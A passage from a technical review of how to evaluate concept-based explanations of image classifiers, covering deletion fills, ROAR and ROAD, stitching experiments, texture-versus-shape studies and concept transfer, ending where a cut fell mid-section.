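Filling a deleted region also adds a shape to the image. If a precise segmentation cuts a hummingbird out of a photograph and grey fills the gap, the image now shows a grey hummingbird in front of flowers. A classifier may still recognise the bird by its outline, which makes the bird look less important than it is. Distribution shift makes concepts look more important than they are, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

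*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A network trained on the edited images can answer correctly just by finding the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the explanation wrongly gets a poor score.

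Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal about an image's class using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which record only which pixels an explanation method had marked. With one method's masks, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs. An existing classifier that was not trained on masks may get much less information from them.

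Their analysis also shows what a good fill has to do. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the edited image. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side is all the information the edited image contains about the class, which limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the contribution of the remaining pixels, which the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add beyond the edited image.

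If the fill is one recognisable colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the edited image, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to find the filled pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when the fill was a constant colour. If nobody can tell which pixels were filled, the last two terms nearly cancel.

### One colour, blur and noise

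ACE pads its segments with a grey of 117.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which Ghorbani and colleagues describe as the default zero value of Inception-V3. An input of zero is neutral in the sense that it adds nothing to the weighted sums in a network's first layer, but the edge of a grey patch and its lack of texture still produce a response. The paper gives this value only for the padding used while finding concepts. It does not state what covered the deleted regions in the deletion test, so anyone repeating it has to guess.

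A fill meant to represent missing content can itself change the prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), by Jain and colleagues, named this problem missingness bias. Grobrügge and colleagues cite the paper for the findings that many fill colours are not neutral and that vision transformers are less sensitive than convolutional networks to the colour and pattern of a mask. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, and an experimenter can leave some of them out instead of filling them, but concepts rarely follow the borders of the patches.

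A constant colour also removes some concepts more thoroughly than others. Filling a region with grey removes a blue and white logo, but grey in place of asphalt still looks a lot like a road. Asphalt could therefore seem unimportant even to a classifier that relied on it.

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of those around it. This makes lettering unreadable and stripes disappear, and the patch has softer edges than a grey one. But broad areas of colour survive, so a blurred patch of calm sea still looks like calm sea. Blur is therefore a reasonable choice for concepts made of fine detail but a poor one for concepts defined by colour. Random noise removes both colour and detail, but it adds a harsh texture that ordinary photographs don't have.

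### Filling from the surroundings

Classical inpainting extends the surrounding colours into the hole, as Vielhaben and colleagues suggested for MCD. Rong and colleagues designed a simple version called noisy linear imputation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with twice as much weight on the four direct neighbours as on the four diagonal ones:

$$x_p = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{q \in N_p} x_q + \frac{1}{12} \sum_{q \in D_p} x_q .$$

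Here $x_p$ is the value of pixel $p$, $N_p$ is the set of its direct neighbours and $D_p$ is the set of its diagonal ones. A missing neighbour is another unknown, so the software solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the exact averages. The filled pixels were much harder to find with this fill than with a constant colour.

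The method works because neighbouring pixels are similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. This similarity is also a weakness, because a fill that predicts the missing pixels well restores what the experimenter wanted to delete. Grobrügge and colleagues raise this objection to inpainting in general.

In a hole the size of a wheel, most pixels have no known neighbours, so the equations produce a smooth transition from one side to the other. The wheel disappears, but the smooth patch may still show where it was. Rong and colleagues tested explanations that mark individual pixels, so it is uncertain how well their fill hides a deleted concept.

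### Masking carried through the layers

HU-MCD passes a mask through the network alongside the image and discards values that come only from masked pixels, so it doesn't need to fill the deleted region. It adapts a method that Balasubramanian and Feizi published in 2023 for convolutional networks, in which each layer computes its values from small windows of the previous layer.

At the edge of the mask, a window contains both visible and masked pixels. Discarding every value computed from such a window shrinks the visible region with each layer, but keeping those values lets masked content affect the output. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore extend the visible region outwards with averages of its border pixels, until the added strip is as wide as the window.

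This doesn't suit the regions in HU-MCD, which come from Segment Anything and closely follow the outlines of objects. Extending a tyre with its own dark colour would produce a uniform dark area and hide the tyre's round shape. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore run the first layer on the whole image and apply the mask only afterwards. In ResNet50, the first layer's windows are 7 pixels wide, so a value at the edge of the tyre also depends on up to three pixels beyond it, which is enough for the network to detect the edge.

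When the visible region is a large background, the same strip includes the border of the object in front, which can reveal the object's shape. To avoid this, Grobrügge and colleagues shrink a mask by the width of the window if it covers more than 25% of the image. They describe the scheme as pragmatic and "not flawless". When the scheme is used for deletion, the strip can include up to three pixels of the deleted concept, which matters most for small concepts such as a distant logo.

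It is unclear how much of HU-MCD's lead over ACE and MCD in the deletion and insertion tests comes from its masking. Grobrügge and colleagues followed the original implementations of ACE and MCD. If they also kept the original fills, the curves reflect differences in fill as well as in concepts. Testing all three methods with the same masking would show how much of the lead comes from the concepts.

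### Retraining on deleted images

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem by making the fill familiar to the network. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top share, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images.

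A steep fall in accuracy after retraining means that the deleted pixels contained information the network could not get from the remaining pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested three common heatmap methods: gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. All three seemed to work without retraining, but when the network was retrained, deleting the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy less than deleting random pixels did. This held for every fraction of pixels tested and on all three datasets.

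The test takes a lot of computation. The study trained five networks on each of 540 edited datasets, or 2,700 in total. Some of these were for a reversed version of the test, which keeps the most important pixels and deletes the rest, much like insertion. This version hardly separated the methods, so retraining seems to be of little use for insertion.

The main objection to retraining, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose a classifier recognises police vans only by their logo. If the experimenter deletes the logo from every training photograph, a new network will learn to use the wheels or the light bar instead. Its accuracy will stay high, so the experimenter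 could wrongly conclude that the logo didn't matter to the original classifier.

Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example shows the same difference. Each input $x$ is a list of 16 numbers,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The list $a$ is zero except in its first four places, so only four of the numbers contain any trace of $z$. The term $d\eta$ is noise that all 16 numbers share. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then deleted the 12 numbers without $z$ first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held up until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR recognised the ranking as bad.

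But the original model does use those 12 numbers. They contain the shared noise, so the model can use them to cancel the noise in the other four. If $\epsilon$ is independent for each number, the best weights are proportional to

$$a - d\,\frac{d \cdot a}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + 0.01},$$

which are generally not zero where $a$ is zero. Deleting the 12 numbers upsets this cancellation, and the model's predictions get worse. A retrained model learns to cancel the noise with the four numbers it has left. The test without retraining is therefore right about what this model depends on, and ROAR is right about which numbers the task requires. Concept-based explanations make claims about a particular network, so ROAR answers a different question from the one they raise.

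### Replacing retraining with a better fill

Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills deleted pixels by noisy linear imputation and keeps the original network instead of retraining it. To check whether this is enough, they ranked eight heatmap methods in several ways. One ranking came from deleting the most relevant pixels first, where a good method makes accuracy fall quickly. Another came from deleting the least relevant pixels first, where a good method keeps accuracy high. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the rankings.

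| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When deleted pixels were replaced with a constant colour, changing only the order of deletion completely changed the ranking of methods. A smoothed version of integrated gradients was the worst of four related methods when the most important pixels were deleted first, and the best when the least important were deleted first. Leakage through the mask could explain both results, because if the masks reveal the class, accuracy stays high whichever pixels are missing. High accuracy counts against a method in the first case and in its favour in the second.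 With imputation, the same method ranked first in both orders.

Retraining then made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues consider it unnecessary. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. The agreement between rankings is encouraging but doesn't prove them correct, since they could all share a bias.

### Compact holes do more damage

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias. They deleted random parts of bird photographs in the CUB-200 collection, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle of the same total area, and retrained the network each time. The table shows the network's accuracy after each retraining.

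| Share deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neither pattern contains any information about the network, but the rectangle looks like a far better explanation. Deleting scattered pixels leaves some of every part of the bird visible, while deleting a rectangle can hide its head completely.

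An explanation method can therefore improve its score by marking more compact areas. Song and colleagues smoothed heatmaps from several methods with two standard image filters, which use only the heatmap and so can't add information about the network. Smoothing still lowered accuracy, which counts as a better result, in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 76 and 78 of 81 with ROAD, though many of the differences were small. Without smoothing, the raggedness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

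A worse explanation can get a better score. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the label always equals the first while the second is random. Half of the networks under study use the first pixel, and the others use the second. One explanation marks whichever pixel the network uses, while another always marks the first. Deleting the first pixel always destroys the information about the label, so the explanation that always marks it gets the better score, although it reveals nothing about any network.

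Concept regions are less scattered than heatmap pixels, but their shapes depend on the segmentation method. Segment Anything produces large regions with clean outlines, while SLIC segments assigned to the same concept may be spread over the whole photograph. A control that deletes random regions of the same area must therefore also match the shape of the concept regions. Otherwise it may do too little damage and make the concept look more important than it is.

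### After ROAD, and regenerating the input

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD's fill only works for images because it relies on neighbouring pixels being alike. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) describes GOAR and F-Fidelity, a 2025 framework, as attempts to make such tests more robust to the unfamiliar inputs that deletion creates.

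Another approach is to fill the hole with plausible content from a generative model. The edited image may then look much more natural, but the model can also put the concept back. For example, it will probably draw a wheel in a round gap under a van. Generated content can also be unfamiliar to the classifier. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev say that Hase, Xie and Bansal documented this danger in 2021.

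D'Amicantonio and Bondarev regenerate the entire input. They study detectors that search surveillance video for unusual events such as robberies. These detectors receive features rather than pixels. The features are lists of numbers that a pretrained network has computed from the video. One model converts the features into a graph of agents, their actions and the outcomes, such as police officers, an arrest and a restrained suspect. A second model adds noise to the original features and reconstructs them using the graph as a guide. The researchers remove something by masking part of the graph before the reconstruction.

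They measured the effect in AUC points. AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that a detector gives a randomly chosen unusual frame a higher score than a normal one. The main results cover six detectors on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos:

| Change to the features | Loss in AUC points |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction with the complete graph | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| Outcomes removed, with the agents and actions leading to them | 4.23 to 6.78 |
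| The same number of random nodes removed | −1.45 to 1.13 |

The first row shows the loss from regeneration alone, which is close to zero. The other two rows show losses relative to that reconstruction. For every detector, removing the outcomes caused a larger loss than removing random nodes, by 4.7 to 8.2 points, and none of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. The size of the change does not explain this difference, because the typical random deletion changed the features more.

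The study also shows that a generator can create the effect it is used to measure. In one variant, the researchers trained the generator so that its reconstructions without the outcomes differed from its complete ones. Removing random nodes then lowered the detectors' scores by up to 42 points, and removing the outcomes lowered the score clearly more for only one of the six detectors. A generator used for deletion should therefore not be trained to produce a contrast between the deletions it will be used to compare.

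The final method still partly has this problem. Its generator only learns to reconstruct features, but the graph encoder is trained to respond strongly when the outcomes are missing from unusual videos. Without this training, removing the outcomes had no more effect than removing random nodes. The comparison of distances rules out the explanation that the features simply moved further, but the training could still have taught the encoder to move them in a direction the detectors are sensitive to. The encoder was also trained not to respond to the removal of background nodes, so D'Amicantonio and Bondarev do not count the lack of effect from removing them as a finding about the detectors.

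The graphs are also uncertain. A vision-language model produced those used for training, and graphs from the three such models the researchers tried matched poorly in how they connected agents, actions and outcomes. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore say their result shows that the detector depends on content the graph controls, not that a concept has been removed. Applying the same design to photographs would require a reconstruction with nothing removed and a test that deletes an equal number of irrelevant items.

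### A procedure for choosing

Kumar and Ahuja's objection to all deletion tests remains, but an experimenter who uses one can at least find out how much the result depends on the fill:

1. Choose at least two fills with different weaknesses, such as grey and inpainting. Use the same fills for every method in the comparison.
2. Check that each fill removes the concept. Pass the filled region through the step that assigns segments to concepts. If the software still finds a wheel, the fill has left or restored one.
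3. Train a small classifier on the masks alone. If it does better than chance on new images, the masks reveal the class, and a fill with visible edges is risky.
4. Measure the damage done by deleting irrelevant regions. Copy each mask to a part of the same photograph that all the methods rank as unimportant, so that the hole has the same size and shape.
5. Report the results for each fill separately, and state whether the ranking of the methods stays the same.

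Suppose an experimenter compares two methods by deleting each method's top concept and measuring how many percentage points accuracy falls. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Method A, grey | Method B, grey | Method A, inpainting | Method B, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top concept deleted | 40 | 34 | 17 | 25 |
| Irrelevant region of the same size and shape deleted | 25 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
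| Difference | 15 | 24 | 14 | 23 |

Method A seems better with grey fill, and method B seems better with inpainting. The ranking changes because method A's regions do a lot of damage when they are grey, even where they cover nothing important (second row). Subtracting this damage puts method B ahead with both fills.

The subtraction is only approximate because the damage also depends on where in the photograph the hole is. The result is most reliable when deleting irrelevant regions does little damage, so among the fills that remove the concept, the one that does the least damage in irrelevant regions should count the most. If the ranking of methods still changes with the fill after the subtraction, the experiment has not established which method is better.

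## Stitching concept pieces into new images

Deletion and insertion leave every visible piece where it was in the photograph. If a classifier recognises a police van from its wheels and logo alone, it may be responding to the pieces themselves or to their relative positions. A stitching experiment places segments of the important concepts at random positions on a blank background to test whether the pieces are enough for the prediction without their original arrangement.

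### ACE's stitched images

Ghorbani and colleagues ran this test on 100 classes, making 100 stitched images for each class from its four most important concepts. Inception-V3 correctly classified more than 80% of the images for 20 classes, including zebra and liner, and more than 40% for over half of the classes.

These thresholds allow an average as low as about 28%, which would happen if 20 classes scored just over 80%, another 31 just over 40% and the rest zero. Up to 49 classes may have scored 40% or less, and the paper doesn't name them. The classifier got every stitched image in the appendix right, so readers can't see what the failures looked like.

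The paper mistakenly gives the chance level as 0.001%. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time. Someone probably added a percent sign to the fraction 0.001. The conclusion still holds, since 40% is far above either figure.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because a classifier's mistakes on strange images aren't random. ImageNet has a class for jigsaw puzzles, and if Inception-V3 tended to label any collage "jigsaw puzzle", that class would score close to 100% whatever the pieces showed. Ghorbani and colleagues could have checked for this without making new images, by counting how often each class's label came up among the 9,900 stitched images of the other classes. If "zebra" hardly ever came up in those images, the high score for zebras would have to come from the zebra pieces.

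The pieces probably came from the training photographs in which ACE had found the concepts. In that case, the classifier had already learned from those exact stripes and jerseys, and pieces from new photographs might give lower scores.

### What a high score supports

For classes with high scores, the pieces are sufficient, at least on a blank background. This doesn't show that they are necessary, or that the classifier uses them in the same way in a whole photograph.

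A high score also doesn't show that arrangement never matters. The classifier may use arrangement when it is available but still recognise the class without it. Stitching also destroys only the arrangement between pieces. ACE's coarsest segments can contain a whole head or a complete wheel, with everything inside in its usual place. An experimenter studying stripes themselves should stitch only fine segments, or at least report scores separately by segment size.

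### The missing controls

The paper reports no stitched images made from random or unimportant segments. The 80% therefore can't be credited to ACE's ranking, because four other pieces of a zebra might have done just as well. At least five comparisons would help:

- **The same pieces in their original places**, on the same blank background. This is one point on an insertion curve, and the difference from the stitched score is the cost of losing the arrangement. All the pieces in an image should come from one photograph, since otherwise the stitched version also mixes different lighting and scales.
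- **Random pieces of the class**, with the same number of pieces and the same total area. They show how much any material from these photographs achieves.
- **Unimportant pieces**, taken from the bottom of the ranking and matched in the same way.
- **Copies of one important piece**, covering the same area as the four different ones. They show whether the classifier needs several concepts or just a lot of one.
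- **The blank image alone**, which shows what the classifier predicts without any evidence.

In the following example, all the numbers are invented.

| Image | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Important pieces in their original places | 75% |
| The same pieces at random positions | 60% |
| Copies of one important piece | 45% |
| Random pieces of the class | 35% |
| Unimportant pieces | 10% |
| Blank image | 0% |

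Losing the arrangement lowers the result by 15 points. Important pieces score 25 points higher than random ones, and this is the part of the 60% that can be attributed to the ranking. This comparison slightly understates the ranking's effect, because a random draw will sometimes include important pieces. Comparing important pieces with unimportant ones avoids this problem, and the 50-point gap shows that the top and bottom of the ranking differ.

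Unimportant pieces still reach 10% accuracy, a hundred times the chance level. Savanna grass, for example, might raise accuracy for zebras, since few other classes have it in the background. The three additional concepts raise accuracy by 15 points over copies of a single piece. If the copies had also reached 60%, the experimenter could say that one concept was sufficient, but not that all four contributed.

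A blank image gets the same prediction every time, so its score for any class is either 0% or 100%. Recording the probability of the class is more informative. If "liner" already has a fairly high probability on an empty pale background, perhaps because the background resembles sky, then adding even poor pieces can make it the top prediction.

With 100 images in each row, the 15-point drop from losing the arrangement has a standard error of about 6.5 points if the two rows use different photographs. Using the same photographs in both rows usually reduces this error. Each photograph should also appear in several random arrangements, because any single placement can happen to cover a logo or cut it off at the edge.

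### Why a pile of pieces can be enough

Ghorbani and colleagues relate their result to two earlier findings about image classifiers. The first comes from Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, who built classifiers called BagNets that cannot use arrangement over long distances. A BagNet looks at an image through small square patches. It computes the evidence for each class from each patch separately and averages it over the image. If $x_1, \dots, x_P$ are the patches, $\phi$ computes the representation of a patch and $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$, then the score of the class (leaving out a constant) is

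$$\ell_k(x) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} w_k \cdot \phi(x_p) .$$

The class score is a sum over patches, regardless of their positions, so moving a piece to another part of the image changes the score only through the patches that straddle the piece's edges. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels in images 224 pixels wide, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that uses the whole image.

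The patches with the most evidence were often small and odd. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A classifier might therefore label a stitched image of fingers and greenery as a tench even if it contains no fish.

Brendel and Bethge also explain why copies of one piece are a useful control. For a network that adds up local evidence, five unconnected wheels are better evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle, because the image doesn't have to include a frame or a saddle. A classifier that works this way should do at least as well on copies of its best piece as on four different pieces of the same total area. If it does clearly better on the four different pieces, it is combining concepts in a way that a simple sum doesn't capture.

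ImageNet can be solved from small patches, but ordinary networks may not solve it this way, so Brendel and Bethge tested some directly. They scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which keeps the local detail but destroys the overall shape. The accuracy of VGG-16, a classifier from 2014, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, so this result doesn't extend to them.

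In another test, which works for any network, they covered several separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If the network adds up local evidence, the separate changes in the class score should add up to the joint change. For VGG-16 they nearly did when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks deviated further from a simple sum. This comparison did not include Inception-V3, so its ability to recognise stitched images fits the idea that it adds up local evidence but doesn't confirm it.

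### Texture against shape

The second finding is that networks trained on ImageNet can rely more on texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images from 16 categories in which shape and texture contradict each other, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time and GoogLeNet, a forerunner of Inception-V3, 68.8%.

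A classifier that responds mainly to texture would be expected to recognise a few patches of zebra skin on a blank background. Even a classifier that doesn't favour texture over shape in a conflict test could score highly, because a stitched image contains no competing shape.

The preference also depends on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in ImageNet with those of randomly chosen paintings and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. This network chose the shape in 81% of conflicts, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. A stitching result for one trained network therefore may not hold for another with the same design.

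### The texture account revised

Two later studies found that the conflict images had exaggerated the role of texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. The texture also contained pieces of outline and colour. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

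They also object to the logic of the test. A network may classify by texture when texture and shape conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, yet depend little on texture in ordinary photographs. They therefore suppressed one kind of information at a time. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid of square tiles and shuffled them. This resembles stitching but keeps every piece of the photograph. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

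| | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP (a vision transformer trained on images with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% |

When Burgert and colleagues instead smoothed away the texture, ResNet50 with basic training kept 79.5% of its accuracy. They conclude that such a network depends mainly on local shape, the outlines of parts such as an eye or a handle. Tiles need to be large to preserve these outlines, because small ones cut through them.

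The size of the pieces should therefore matter a lot for stitching. Each tile covers about 11% of the image in the 3 × 3 grid and just under 3% in the 6 × 6 grid. ACE's coarsest segments fall between these two sizes on average, but its finer ones are smaller than the tiles that ruined ResNet50's accuracy. Segments have the advantage that they tend to follow outlines instead of cutting across them as tiles do. Still, if stitched images of large segments scored high and those of fine segments scored low, that would suggest that the classifier needs the shapes of parts and not just their surfaces.

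The percentages apply to easy photographs, because Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently. They also acknowledge that the edges between shuffled tiles may disturb a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some modern training methods cut blocks out of the training images, so familiarity with such edges may partly explain the better-trained networks' scores. Stitched images have the same weakness because their pieces also have artificial edges.

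Two grid sizes give only two points on a curve. *CODI* (2026), which presents a method for training vision transformers without labels, tests the models on a range of grids, from the intact image to one in which all 196 patches move separately. A stitching experiment could similarly move the pieces gradually further from their original places. If accuracy drops after only a slight move, the cause is more likely to be the disturbed edges between neighbouring pieces than the lost layout of the whole object.

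In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem, that networks can hardly recognise the conflict images. When convolutional networks could choose among all their classes, they named the shape's class in only 4% of cases on average and the texture's class in 21%. The published preferences leave out all the other answers, so a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture has the same preference as one with 80% and 20%.

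Their own benchmark tests shape and texture in separate images. Its 6,000 images come from 20 categories that people and networks can recognise from shape or texture alone. On these images, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, or almost none, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. Because they chose categories with a distinctive shape or texture, the 0.49 may not hold for ImageNet as a whole. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, the more accurate ones tended to make better use of both shape and texture.

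Their score would also suit stitched images. It uses the rank $r_i$ of the correct class among all the classes for image $i$, and averages its reciprocal over $N$ images:

$$R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i} .$$

An image scores 1 if the classifier ranks the correct class first, ½ if it ranks it second and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. Ghorbani and colleagues counted only images whose correct class came first. If the classifier ranks "police van" second after "ambulance" for every stitched police van, the class scores 0% in their test but 0.5 on this measure. The pieces would then contain a lot of the evidence, but not enough to distinguish a police van from an ambulance.

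### Networks that do use arrangement

Shuffling and stitching test how well a network classifies images without the usual arrangement of parts. Testing whether it can use the arrangement requires images whose classes differ only in arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network passes only if it recognises both. A network that ignores arrangement tends to give the same answer for both images, so it gets at most one right. With nine categories, a network that guesses separately for each image passes one time in 81, or 1.2%.

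They tested 86 networks:

| Network | Pairs with both objects recognised | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, patches of 33 pixels | 5.5% | 61.28% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.67% | – |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 23.61% | 76.35% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.11% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with captions | 77.78% | 74.96% |

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP classify ordinary photographs about equally well, but SigLIP is far better at using the arrangement of the pieces. The scores are consistent with a test of 72 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is then only five pairs and could easily be chance, but SigLIP's lead is unlikely to be. The BagNet's low score rules out the explanation that networks recognise the objects from small details where two pieces meet, because a BagNet can detect those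 details and they hardly help it.

Doshi and colleagues also looked at where in the network the arrangement has its effect. The patches in a vision transformer exchange information in a step called attention. The score dropped sharply when the researchers limited this exchange in DINOv2's middle layers to patches at most two steps apart, but hardly changed when they allowed only longer-distance exchanges. The network therefore combines information from distant parts of the image, which a BagNet cannot do.

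CLIP, which was trained on captions, kept 76% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled small tiles, about as much as people did. SigLIP, also trained on captions, was among the best at the anagrams. Although these are different networks, the two results suggest that a network can be good at using arrangement and still recognise most things without it. For such a network, a high stitching score would be a misleading guide to how it processes a whole photograph.

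Training classifiers on stylised images, as Geirhos and colleagues did, raised their preference for shape but had little or no effect on their anagram scores. A published shape preference therefore can't be used to infer how much stitching will reduce a classifier's performance. Experimenters can measure this directly by comparing its performance on the stitched pieces with its performance on the same pieces in their original places.

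The importance of arrangement also depends on the task. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained on faces detected changes in both the layout of a face and its features. By contrast, classifiers in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) identified which image generator produced a picture with 99.43% accuracy from shuffled patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and 92.49% from shuffled patches of 8 by 8. The researchers trained these classifiers on shuffled images, so the results show that small patches contain enough information for the task. As with retraining after deletion, the results don't show what a classifier trained on intact pictures would use.

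### Moving concept values between inputs

Concepts can also be recombined inside the network. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) studied a convolutional network called Xception that detects deepfakes (images or videos of people that software has generated or altered) by labelling faces as real or fake. They extracted 16 concepts from one of the network's later layers, including one that mostly covers the nose.

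They split the representation of an input into a base and a set of concept values. The base is the part for which every concept is exactly on the threshold between present and absent. The concept values $u$ say how far the input deviates from this neutral point along each concept's direction. If the rows of $D$ are the 16 directions, the representations of a source input $s$ and a target input $t$ are

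$$X_s = B_s + D^{\top} u_s \qquad \text{and} \qquad X_t = B_t + D^{\top} u_t .$$

The researchers then combined the source's base with the target's concept values,

$$X_{\text{new}} = B_s + D^{\top} u_t ,$$

and passed the result through the rest of the network. The prediction agreed with that for the target in 87.34% of cases.

A stitched image shows whether pieces of a photograph are enough for the prediction, but it doesn't test the explanation's own numbers, because the network recomputes everything from the pixels. The transfer tests whether those numbers produce the same prediction when the rest of the representation comes from another input. It also needs no blank background and doesn't create artificial edges in the image.

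The transfer tests only the layers after the one where it takes place, so it can't show that a recognisable nose in a photograph produces the values of the nose concept. It may also create a combined representation that no real photograph would produce.

The 87.34% is hard to judge because the detector has only two possible outputs, so the source and target often have the same prediction before the transfer. This happens in 50% of random pairs if the detector labels half of the inputs fake, and in 68% if it labels 80% fake. Assuming the transfer never changes the prediction in these pairs, it changed the prediction as intended in about 75% of the remaining pairs in the first case and about 60% in the second. Reporting only pairs with different predictions would be clearer.

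Vanian and colleagues tried between 12 and 24 concepts and settled on 16 partly because of how well the transfer worked, so their transfer figure may be somewhat inflated. They also report that about 25 directions capture more than 90% of the variation in this layer, so 16 concepts could account for a large part of it. Replacing most of a representation with the target's will usually produce the target's prediction, even if the directions mean nothing.

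In a second experiment, they added or removed selected concepts in inputs that the detector had misclassified, which corrected 99.8% of the classifications. Because there are only two possible answers, any large enough change away from the wrong one produces the right one. Without a comparison to changes of the same size in random directions, the 99.8% is only weak evidence that these particular concepts matter.

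*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), which transfers symbolic operations inside a network, describes suitable controls. It compares each real transfer with 32 transfers in random directions, one transfer of the wrong operation and four that should change nothing, such as replacing a representation with itself. The random and wrong transfers have the same length as the real one, so a larger effect from the real transfer can't be due to a larger change. For the deepfake detector, the equivalent would be to transfer the target's values along 16 random directions, scaled to the same total length. If the prediction then followed the target in 80% of cases, only the remaining 7 percentage points of the original result could be attributed to the concepts.

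The transfer also doesn't test whether the arrangement of concepts matters. The representation has a separate list of numbers for each position in the image, so the target's concept values presumably keep their positions, with the nose still in the middle of the face. An experimenter could shuffle the positions of these values before adding them to the source's base, and compare the agreement with that of the ordinary transfer. This would measure how much agreement falls when the arrangement is lost inside the network, just as moving the pieces measures it for a stitched image.

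## Deleting concepts inside the network

Deleting a concept from a photograph leaves a hole, and anything used to fill it has side effects. Many recent studies avoid this by deleting the concept from the network's representation at one layer. Most methods since ACE describe concepts as directions in the space of representations, so an experimenter can subtract one there without deciding which pixels belong to it. The test is also fast, because the network computes each representation once and reruns only the later layers for each deletion. As with concept transfer, though, the test covers only those later layers.

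### From representations to concept amounts

*FACE* describes a deletion procedure for concepts that come from non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind ICE and CRAFT:

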